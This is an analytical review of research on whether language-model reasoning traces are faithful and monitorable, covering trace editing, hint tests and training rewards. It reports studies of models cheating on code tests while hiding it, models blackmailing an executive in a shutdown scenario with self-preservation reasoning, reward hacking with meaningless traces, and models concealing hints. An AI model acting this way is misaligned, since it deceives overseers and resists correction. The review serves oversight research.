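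The type of flaw that interested them most is the "miracle step", in which the correct result suddenly appears after confused or irrelevant work. To find out where such results come from, they had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was on this list for 83% of problems with a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw. Many of the answers were whole numbers between 0 and 999 or algebraic expressions, so luck alone is unlikely to explain these rates.

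Mang and colleagues suspect that many of these problems and their answers were in the model's original training text, though they acknowledge the link is only a correlation. If they are right, a miracle step is a wrong step that the model didn't need, because it could produce the answer without the derivation.

### Training that makes traces more informative

There is better news about whether a trace reveals what influenced the model. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps with rewards for correct answers and the right format. They measured monitorability, which is how reliably someone reading the trace can detect a particular influence on the answer. In most of their tests, they added a hint to the question and asked another language model to judge from the trace whether the hint had affected the answer. The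 score is

sensitivity × specificity

where sensitivity is the share of real influences that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of unaffected responses that it correctly clears. A judge that detects 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60, while one that always suspects the hint scores zero.

The score often rose quickly in the first 300 steps and then stalled, but the gains depended on the training data. In the table, the early gain is the improvement from the starting score to the best score in the first 300 steps, and the late gain is any later change from that best score.

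| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are overstated because picking the best of several checkpoints makes random variation look like improvement. The differences between kinds of data are more reliable. Training on instruction-following data, which rewards a model for obeying explicit constraints, helped even when the researchers added it after 600 steps of other training. Accuracy didn't predict the score well, and training on very hard mathematics problems left the score at 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

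These gains are in disclosure and don't show that the steps became more valid. It is also unclear whether the trace became more causally important. Xiong and colleagues found that higher scores went with more attention from the trace and answer to the question, and less from the answer to the trace. They warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model writes an accurate-looking account of an answer that it took straight from the question. But when they changed the conclusions of traces, the versions of one of the two models that scored well on hints also tended to follow the altered traces. For the other model, this held in mathematics but not consistently elsewhere.

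### A few good examples first

The simplest remedy for unused traces is to show the model some good ones before rewarding its answers. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on these traces without the final answers, then continued with answer-only reward as before. The approximate scores at the end of training were:

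| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This makes sense because an answer-only reward can reinforce only traces the model already writes, and without examples the model almost never wrote out intermediate results on these tasks. A few dozen examples were enough to get it to write useful traces that the reward could reinforce.

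This approach requires good traces, which are easy to get from a stronger model, but for the hardest problems there may be no stronger model. Neither score measures whether the new traces were valid. Uesato's results suggest that this approach may also help with validity. When the DeepMind group trained on human solutions first and then rewarded correct answers, 12.1% of the correct answers had a wrong step in their traces, compared with 19.8% without the human solutions.

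### Rewarding the two scores directly

Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of their scores to the reward:

reward = correctness of the answer + SR

or

reward = correctness of the answer + CIR

To save computation, they calculated CIR from ten cuts instead of one at every token. Training with either reward raised that reward's own score and usually the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same. Since a model could raise SR just by repeating the question in its trace, they also tested a stricter version of SR that first removes any paraphrase of the question, and that score also improved. The method needs no example traces, but the SR reward requires calls to a second model for every response.

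Some of the printed traces show that a model can earn these rewards without reasoning any better. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that will make a short string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward said it would fill in two lists, wrote about forty unexplained numbers beginning with 992, 210 and 689, and answered 557. The model trained with the SR reward discussed the string but concluded that the smallest number of swaps was −1.

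This may be because the CIR formula gives the most credit when the answer stays unlikely until the end of the trace, which a model can achieve by making its answer depend on arbitrary text. The correctness reward should discourage this on tasks that the model can solve. On tasks where it almost never succeeds, nearly all the reward it can earn comes from the CIR term, and the researchers found that neither reward reliably improved accuracy on those tasks.

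### Grading the steps

To reduce wrong steps, Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of grader to score solutions step by step. One learned from human labels whether each step was correct. The other was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and learned to predict this after every step. Starting from the model trained on human solutions, they used each grader to select solutions for further training and to pick the final response. Among responses with correct answers, the share containing a wrong step fell to 3.8% with the grader trained on step labels and 3.4% with the one trained on final answers.

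The second grader worked surprisingly well, given that it had no information about steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset. Still, it shows that training on answers can favour valid steps if the reward comes from a learned grader instead of directly from the answer.

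Ding and colleagues keep the answer reward but subtract a penalty for flawed positives, so a fully correct response earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong response −1. GRPO compares each response with its group, so the effect of the 0 changes as the model improves. If 12 of 16 responses are wrong, 2 are flawed positives and 2 are fully correct, the average reward is −0.63, and training still reinforces the flawed positives because they score above average. Once fully correct responses outnumber wrong ones, the average rises above zero and training makes flawed positives less likely. In the invented example with three kinds of trace, the penalty would give valid traces a higher reward than flawed ones, instead of the same reward.

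The researchers made this change gradual because treating flawed positives as failures from the start slowed the model's early improvement, although it still ended up more accurate than with answer-only reward. With the gradual penalty, they report fewer flawed positives and better accuracy on competition mathematics and science questions at nearly every stage. The method requires a second model to read every correct response during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error in a solution, using labels from Qwen3-32B, so it probably misses some of the same errors as Qwen3-32B.

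Mang and colleagues replace the answer reward altogether. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric, a checklist of what a sound solution must do, such as justify a general claim with more than examples. A small grader then scores each response from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and the score is the reward. Compared with answer-only training, the number of flaws changed as follows:

| Type of flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
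|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions not checked | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The researchers attribute the rise in the last row to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more room for harmless slips. They also measured the chance of getting at least one correct answer with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts at a problem from AIME 2024, which rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged the soundness of these solutions, so it might have favoured the model trained on its standards, but a comparison with human judgments found no such preference. Both percentages are probably still too high, because a judge that occasionally passes a bad solution has many opportunities to do so in 1,024 attempts.

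This method depends on a model strong enough to write good rubrics. The grader also misses errors, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

A rubric score for the whole response also has the same weakness as an answer reward, because every token in the response gets equal credit. Xie and colleagues instead have a language model link each item in the rubric to a numbered step. They add up the points for that step, compare the total with the same-numbered step in the model's other responses to the problem, and give the resulting credit only to the tokens in that step:

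credit for a token = advantage from the answer + advantage of its step

A response that cancels the sixes could then keep its credit for the correct answer while losing some for the line that cancels them. Comparing responses step by step isn't always fair, because step 3 in one response may do something quite different from step 3 in another.

On six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% after this training, compared with 69.0% when the rubric score applied to the whole response and 58.5% with GRPO on answers alone. The response-level version had taught the model to keep rechecking its work. Its responses averaged 25 self-correcting phrases, and 48.1% of them got stuck in some kind of loop, compared with 26.5% when individual steps received credit. The researchers also report that all 14 correct answers on AIME 2025 came with entirely correct steps, compared with 10 of 12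 under the response-level rubric, so the difference depends on two responses. The method needed rubrics from GPT-5 for 16,000 problems.

Rewarding reasoning steps can make traces less valid if the reward is crude. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, rewarding it for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. It reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when only answers were rewarded. But the results table shows that its traces were less valid, at 22% compared with 40%, although the abstract describes them as more valid. The model had learned to write many more steps than it needed, and some contradicted each other. A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer gave 60% validity and 61.1% accuracy. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so only the large differences mean much.

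### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Graders need someone to decide what a good step looks like. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that avoids this by asking only how much the trace reveals about what the model does next. GRPO already samples several responses to each question. For each one, they compare the probability of its output after its own trace with the average probability of that output after all the sampled traces:

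reward = [ln p(output | question, own trace) − ln(average of p(output | question, trace))] / length of output

Suppose there are four traces, and a one-token answer has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer has probability 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because swapping the traces makes no difference.

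On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The researchers cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on less informative ones. They also penalise changes in how the model responds to a given trace. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving words private meanings, as with the shuffled vocabulary in the cup game.

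They tested the method on models whose traces they had deliberately made worse. In one experiment, they had trained Qwen2.5-7B to cheat on programming tests without mentioning it in the trace. A second language model, which read only the traces, caught 1.4% of the cheating. After Qwen went through the new training, the second model caught 37.4% of the cheating that remained and raised false alarms on 3.9% of honest responses. Qwen also cheated in 26.6% of responses, down from 86.3%. When the researchers swapped traces between the old and new versions of Qwen, they found that most of the improvement in its code came from the new traces, so these traces were evidently affecting what it wrote.

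In another experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which made the traces less complete and harder to follow. The new reward recovered 56% of the lost quality on difficult science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

A trace can be informative about the output without containing any reasoning. Under the formula, the trace "I will answer 1/4" earns a high reward if the other traces lead to different answers. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar's group, shows that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to be useful to a monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the related criticism that the reward can encourage information unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect.

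*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a more targeted method for cases where the reward favours something the developer didn't intend. A program compares responses from different points in training and generates several descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. It keeps the description that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt, and the model being trained then learns to state that description in its trace. This could reveal a hidden incentive to a reader, but it doesn't check the steps in the trace.

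Anwar and colleagues also tested whether their reward, which was designed to make traces informative, made ordinary traces more causally important. They counted a passage as consequential if adding it to the trace clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before the new training, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on difficult science questions contained at least one such passage. Afterwards 45.5% did, an increase well within the margin of error, and the average trace had grown from 71 sentences to 115.

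## Editing the trace to see whether the answer changes

Yu's group tested causal importance by cutting traces short. Other researchers delete a step, insert an error, reword a passage, let the model rewrite the trace from a chosen sentence, or add a sentence that the model didn't write. If the answer changes, that is fairly good evidence that the trace had some influence. An unchanged answer can have several causes, and many papers consider only one of them.

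### The first edits

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Brauner and colleagues edited the traces of language models prompted to reason step by step. This was a year before the first reasoning models. The paper illustrates its four edits with the calculation 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120.

| Edit | Procedure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Keep only the first lines and ask for the answer at once | Whether the missing lines contributed anything |
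| Inserting a mistake | Change 120 to 100, then regenerate the rest of the trace | Whether the answer follows a wrong step |
| Paraphrasing | Write "times" for "×", then regenerate the rest | Whether the exact wording carries information |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with dots | Whether extra tokens help without any content |

The results varied widely between tasks. According to a summary of the work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, answers were most sensitive to cuts and mistakes in the trace on AQuA and LogiQA, which consist of algebra and logic problems, and least sensitive on ARC and OpenBookQA, which mostly test knowledge of school science. Neither extra tokens nor particular wording seemed to explain why traces helped. These results fit the view that traces matter most when a problem needs several steps that depend on one another.

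Lanham and colleagues also found that on most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their traces. They suggested using smaller models where faithful reasoning is important. But their comparison across sizes measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. A better model gets more questions right both ways, so its answers agree more often even if it uses its traces just as much. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*.

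### A result written twice

Suppose a model can't multiply 17 by 24 without writing anything down, and its trace has two lines:

17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408
So the product is 408.

The model then answers 408. An experimenter who edits the trace without letting the model rewrite it might see this:

| Edit | Answer |
|---|---|
| Delete the first line | 408, copied from the second |
| Delete the second line | 408, copied from the first |
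| Delete both lines | A guess |
| Change 408 to 418 in both lines | 418 |

Deleting one line at a time gives both lines an importance of zero, although the answer came from the trace. Real traces are full of such redundancy, because models restate, check and summarise their results. Deleting pairs of lines would solve the problem here, but not if the model had written the result three times. Testing every pair would also take many tests, since a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs.

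A step is also redundant if it only repeats a fact from the question, because the model can still read that fact with the step deleted.

### Deleting one step at a time

In Basu and Chakraborty (2026), *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, single deletions are the main test. The study covers 16 models and up to six tasks. For each response, the researchers removed one reasoning sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it reached the original answer, which they call sufficiency. These are some of the results on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems:

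| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |

On 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. In their example, a patient's blood test points to a blocked vessel after a heart procedure, and the model gives the same diagnosis without the step about the test. But the test is presumably still in the question, and the other symptoms point to the same diagnosis.

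The study's data contain a clear case of redundancy. Writing out steps raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K by 55 percentage points, yet deleting a step changed its answer less than 4% of the time. The researchers call this pattern scaffolding and conclude that the trace helps through its structure rather than its content. But a trace that contains every important result twice would produce the same numbers.

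Their experiment with artificial film reviews supports the redundancy explanation. When a review contained one clear cue, deleting a step changed the answers of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B in 3% to 18% of cases. When a review described both bad acting and a beautiful story, each step held evidence that the others didn't repeat, and deleting one changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases.

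Some of the other numbers may be misleading. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on film reviews when told to answer directly, although guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model usually failed to produce a usable answer. Basu and Chakraborty tried more explicit instructions, still got 0%, and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning.

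At the other extreme, deleting a step changed o4-mini's verdict on film reviews 88% of the time, which is strange for a capable model that can presumably still read the review. The deleted steps must also have come from the model's visible response, since OpenAI withholds its raw trace. The paper attributes such high scores to reinforcement learning, but it classified Grok-4 as lacking that training partly because its score was low.

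### Could have, and did

Suppose a stronger model can multiply 17 by 24 in a single pass, so it answers 408 even when the entire trace is deleted. This shows that the model can answer without the trace, but it may still use the trace when it has one, just as someone who knows a friend's phone number may still read it off a screen.

Changing both lines to 418 gives the experimenter a second piece of evidence.

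| Answer with no trace | Answer after both lines say 418 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 418 | The model didn't need the trace but used it |
| 408 | 408 | The model ignored the trace, or noticed the error |
| A guess | 418 | The model needed the trace and used it |
| A guess | 408 | The model added 340 and 68, which were still in the trace |

Removing the trace can't distinguish the first two rows. Those rows should also become more common as no-trace capability improves.

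The second row is ambiguous even with both tests, because the edit makes the trace disagree with the question, and a model may handle that differently from the usual case. Some of the very small Transformers in Wang, Alazali and Zhong's experiment compared the trace with the question, and their outputs became uncertain when the two conflicted. A model that normally copies its answer from the trace might recalculate only when the trace conflicts with the question.

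### Inserting an error

After inserting an error, the experimenter has to decide what to do with the rest of the trace. If the later lines stay, they may contain correct results that the model can copy. If the model writes new ones, it may correct the error. If the experimenter deletes them, the model has to answer from the earlier lines, which may be enough.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the first reasoning step of a system based on GPT-4o and let it rewrite the rest. A second model judged whether the new answer meant the same as the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the edited trace began by denying that humans cause global warming, yet the final answer was almost identical to the original.

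Khanzadeh takes this as proof that the traces are "Reasoning Theater". But the paper also reports that the system often corrected the contradiction in the next steps and returned to its original position. In those cases the corrected steps, which are part of the trace, may well have produced the answer. The percentages are also rough, since the paper gives the sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another.

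Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the third option and discarded everything after the error. A typical edit changed "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". They measured the model's margin, which is how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one, and calculated

loss = (margin before − margin after) / |margin before| × 100

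If the margin drops from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. On GSM8K, the average loss was about 96% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 97% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of artificial logic problems, Gemma-2-9B's loss was −52%, meaning its margin grew when its trace contained an error. It answered 99% of those problems correctly, so it probably got little help from the trace.

The paper is best known for its "reasoning horizon", the point after which further steps supposedly contribute little. It puts this at 70% to 85% of the way through a trace. The results table shows a wider range:

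| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

These positions range from 63% to 100% of the way through the trace. They mark the step where an error did the most damage, which isn't necessarily the last step that matters. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an error late in the trace may do little harm because the earlier steps were already sufficient. The study used 100 examples per task and three small models that aren't reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about where a modern trace stops influencing the answer.

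### The sentence where the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models with forced early answers: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. The problems covered competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

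They excluded traces for problems the model got right with no trace, and traces that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This addresses much of the "could have" problem, but it also means the results apply only where traces help.

Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problem set. Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident in a different answer, which it later dropped. Traces with such changes averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others. This suggests that the first part of a trace shapes the answer.

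To compare the two parts, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 in either direction. The table shows the share of AIME 2025 answers that stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Edits before the boundary | Edits after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. But their comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because they removed the later text when they edited the earlier text, but left the earlier text intact when they edited the later text. The model therefore had an intact copy of its results only in the second case. Even so, changing half the numbers in the later text altered 28% of the answers, so the model was still using them.

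Much of the text after the boundary is the model rechecking its work. These rechecks mostly found nothing wrong, because one that overturned a confident answer would usually have moved the boundary later. They had no effect on the answer, but might have if there had been an error to find. The researchers warn against concluding that this text is useless, since it may help with follow-up questions or with calibrating the model's confidence.

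### Letting the model write the alternative

A competent model would rarely write "15 × 2 = 32" or stop in the middle of a calculation to announce an answer, so edits like these put it in situations that were rare in its training. The model may treat the strange sentence as a mistake and ignore it, in which case the test underestimates the trace's influence. Or the edit may confuse the model and make the trace look more important than it is. Researchers call such unlikely text off-policy, and text that the model might have written itself on-policy.

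Resampling avoids the problem. The experimenter keeps only the part of the trace before a chosen sentence and has the model write many new endings from there. Comparing these with endings generated after the original sentence shows how much that sentence changed the outcome.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They generated 100 endings from each position and kept only those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. The importance of a sentence is KL(p, q), where p gives the probabilities of the answers after a different sentence and q gives them after the original one. This is the same quantity as in Yu's score, but summed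 over all possible answers. If the original sentence leads to the correct answer 90% of the time, the alternatives lead to it 40% of the time, and all other endings give the same wrong answer, the importance is about 0.75.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer of 19 (the leading zero doesn't count). Resampling identifies sentence 13 as the turning point, but forcing an early answer misses it because the model has a plan by then but hasn't calculated anything.

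The same difference appeared across the 20 traces. Calculations scored as most important when the model was forced to answer early, while plans and sentences where the model expresses doubt or backtracks scored higher under resampling. I would expect both results, since a plan determines which calculation follows and the calculation produces the number.

Resampling doesn't solve the redundancy problem. If the model resamples the line 17 × 24 = 408, it will nearly always calculate 408 again another way, so the line gets a low score even though the answer depends on it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully dealt with outcomes with several sufficient causes.

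*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses part of this. Each time the deleted idea came back later in the trace, they resampled from that point, until it no longer reappeared. The number of rounds measures how persistent the idea is, and the traces without it show what difference it made.

They applied this to a test in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. In traces that led to blackmail, four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences about the importance of their own survival. These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the executive. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. These results give little support for treating the survival sentences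 as the motive, although the researchers don't regard them as proof that self-preservation played no part.

They also tested whether off-policy text gives misleading results. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into traces from the blackmail test and a similar test about whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. The model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, which could explain part of the difference.

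### Planting a thought

Text that researchers write into a trace can have a large effect if it is blunt enough. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (ACL 2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one item that appeared in nearly every list, such as Einstein. The researchers then added to the trace a reason to leave that item out, and the model continued from there. "Extreme" reasons expressed hatred of humans, while "plausible" ones were milder, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

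After each list, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted the answer as a disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Item still listed: extreme | Item still listed: plausible | Disclosed: extreme | Disclosed: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
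| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. The trace clearly can control the answer. But the inserted text names the item to avoid, so it works much like an instruction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the models' ordinary reasoning influences their answers.

The low disclosure rates concern what models write when asked afterwards. The trace itself contained the reason, so anyone who read it would have known why Einstein was missing. DeepSeek-R1's rates may also be too low, because the paper describes asking the follow-up question for all 30,000 edited samples, which would include lists that still contained the item.

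Hao and colleagues describe the false explanations as concealment. The models may instead answer "why" with whatever reason sounds likely, without drawing on the earlier trace. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. The researchers asked six reasoning models for a haiku on one topic and inserted a different topic into their internal state. When made to quote the request, the models gave the inserted topic. A model can evidently give a false account of a conversation because its internal record is wrong.

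### How much influence passes through the trace

Mediation scores try to measure what share of an effect passes through the trace. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, ran a model once with a trace and once without. They then replaced its internal activations at the trace tokens with activations from the run without a trace, and measured how much the log-probability of a reference answer dropped. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace. The score is

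max(0, trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

If the drops are 3 and 1, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means that replacing the trace did no more damage than the control.

Scores were zero on both factual questions and 0.56, 0.37 and zero on the three logic problems, and the paper concludes that models often bypass their traces. The evidence is very weak. The main results come from eight prompts and a model with only half a billion parameters, and the reference answer for the problem that scored 0.56 was wrong. On one of the factual questions, the control caused a large drop, so the zero may only show that the model was easy to disrupt. Before any replacement, the model gave the reference answers probabilities between about 2 in 100 billion and 5 in a million, so the scores describe changes in the probability of text that the model would almost never write.

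Macar and colleagues measured mediation using only text. They gave multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, to a version of DeepSeek-R1. For 40 questions, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the trace's first sentence, its first two, and so on into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

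The more of the trace the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and they conclude that the hint had influenced many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. The gradual increase alone is weaker evidence for this, since copying more of any trace that ends in B will tend to push the model towards B. But the increase does show that the traces carried much of the hint's influence, even though they contained no mention of the hint.

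### Testing the tests

Nobody knows how much an ordinary model uses its trace, so these measurements can't be checked against a known answer. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think to have known faults. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved at most 18% of the time without a trace and more than 92% of the time with one.

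| Version | What its training examples contained | Edit that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | The correct answer in the prompt, followed by a normal trace | Removing the trace should make little difference |
| Coded | Traces with numbers and key words replaced according to a codebook | Paraphrasing should destroy the information |
| Internalised | Traces about a different kind of puzzle | Substituting an unrelated trace should make little difference |

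For the first edit, they compared the probability p of the model's answer after its trace with the probability r of the same answer without one:

necessity = (ln p − ln r) / −(ln p + ln r)

The score approaches 1 when the answer becomes very unlikely without the trace, and it is zero when the trace makes no difference. Intermediate scores can mislead because a small increase in probability can score almost as high as a large one. A trace that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90 scores 0.91, and one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 scores 0.83. The other two edits have similar formulas.

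As training progressed, each edit distinguished the version it was meant to expose from the original model. Some signals appeared faster than others, and the paraphrasing signal was strongest early in training, then tended to fade. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking all three measures throughout training.

The result for post-hoc traces was an easy test of the necessity score, because the post-hoc version had the correct answer in its prompt even when the researchers removed its trace. It could simply repeat the number it had just read. The result therefore confirms only that the score can identify a model that could have answered without its trace.

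A harder test would be to leave the correct answer in the prompt and change the trace so that it leads to a different number. If the model then gave the number from the trace, its answer would depend on the trace, even though that trace counted as post-hoc under the necessity score.

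## Changing the question to see whether the trace says what mattered

Editing a trace tests whether it affected the answer. To test whether a trace includes what influenced the answer, researchers change the question instead, usually by adding a hint towards one of the possible answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete trace would include the hint.

### Counting the answers that a hint changed

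The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint towards a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

As *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes it, the score is

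disclosure rate = switches to the hint whose trace credits the hint / all switches to the hint

Suppose a researcher runs this on 100 questions with four options each. With the hint, the model keeps its answer on 40 questions, switches to the hinted option on 40, and switches to one of the other two options on 20. Of the 40 traces that end in the hinted option, 12 mention the hint, so the disclosure rate is 30%.

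But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and a model that would have switched anyway has nothing to disclose. The 20 switches to the other two options give an idea of how often this happens, since the hint didn't point to either of them. That is about 10 per option, so about 10 of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well. The corrected rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. In general,

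corrected rate = mentions / (switches to the hint − switches elsewhere / (number of options − 2))

The correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options. This assumption fails when the hint is correct, because a model that answers a question a second time is more likely to switch to the right answer than to a particular wrong one. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, a 2025 study by a group that evaluates AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 graduate-level science questions twice, with no hint either time. It got 52 wrong on the first try and 16 of those right on the second. If the second prompt had included a correct hint, all 16 could have been counted as hidden uses of the hint.

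*CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test. It uses only wrong hints, only questions that the model first answered correctly, and open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

### From GPT-3.5 to the first reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test before reasoning models existed. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Turpin argued in a post, *Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting*, that the result didn't fully condemn reasoning traces, because researchers hadn't yet tried very hard to make them faithful.

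*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested seven kinds of cue and found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

The best-known results are less encouraging. They come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in April 2025 by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with correct and incorrect hints. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or made-up metadata that contained the answer. Others were meant to be more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer.

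| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 25% | 39% |
| All the worrying kinds | 20% | 29% |
| Unauthorized access | 41% | 19% |

The middle row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The rates differed even more between individual hints. METR points out that in Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed a hint 60% of the time when it was someone's opinion and 0% of the time when it was hidden in grading code. METR repeated the tests on that model and got the same results within the margin of error, so the low rates weren't due to chance.

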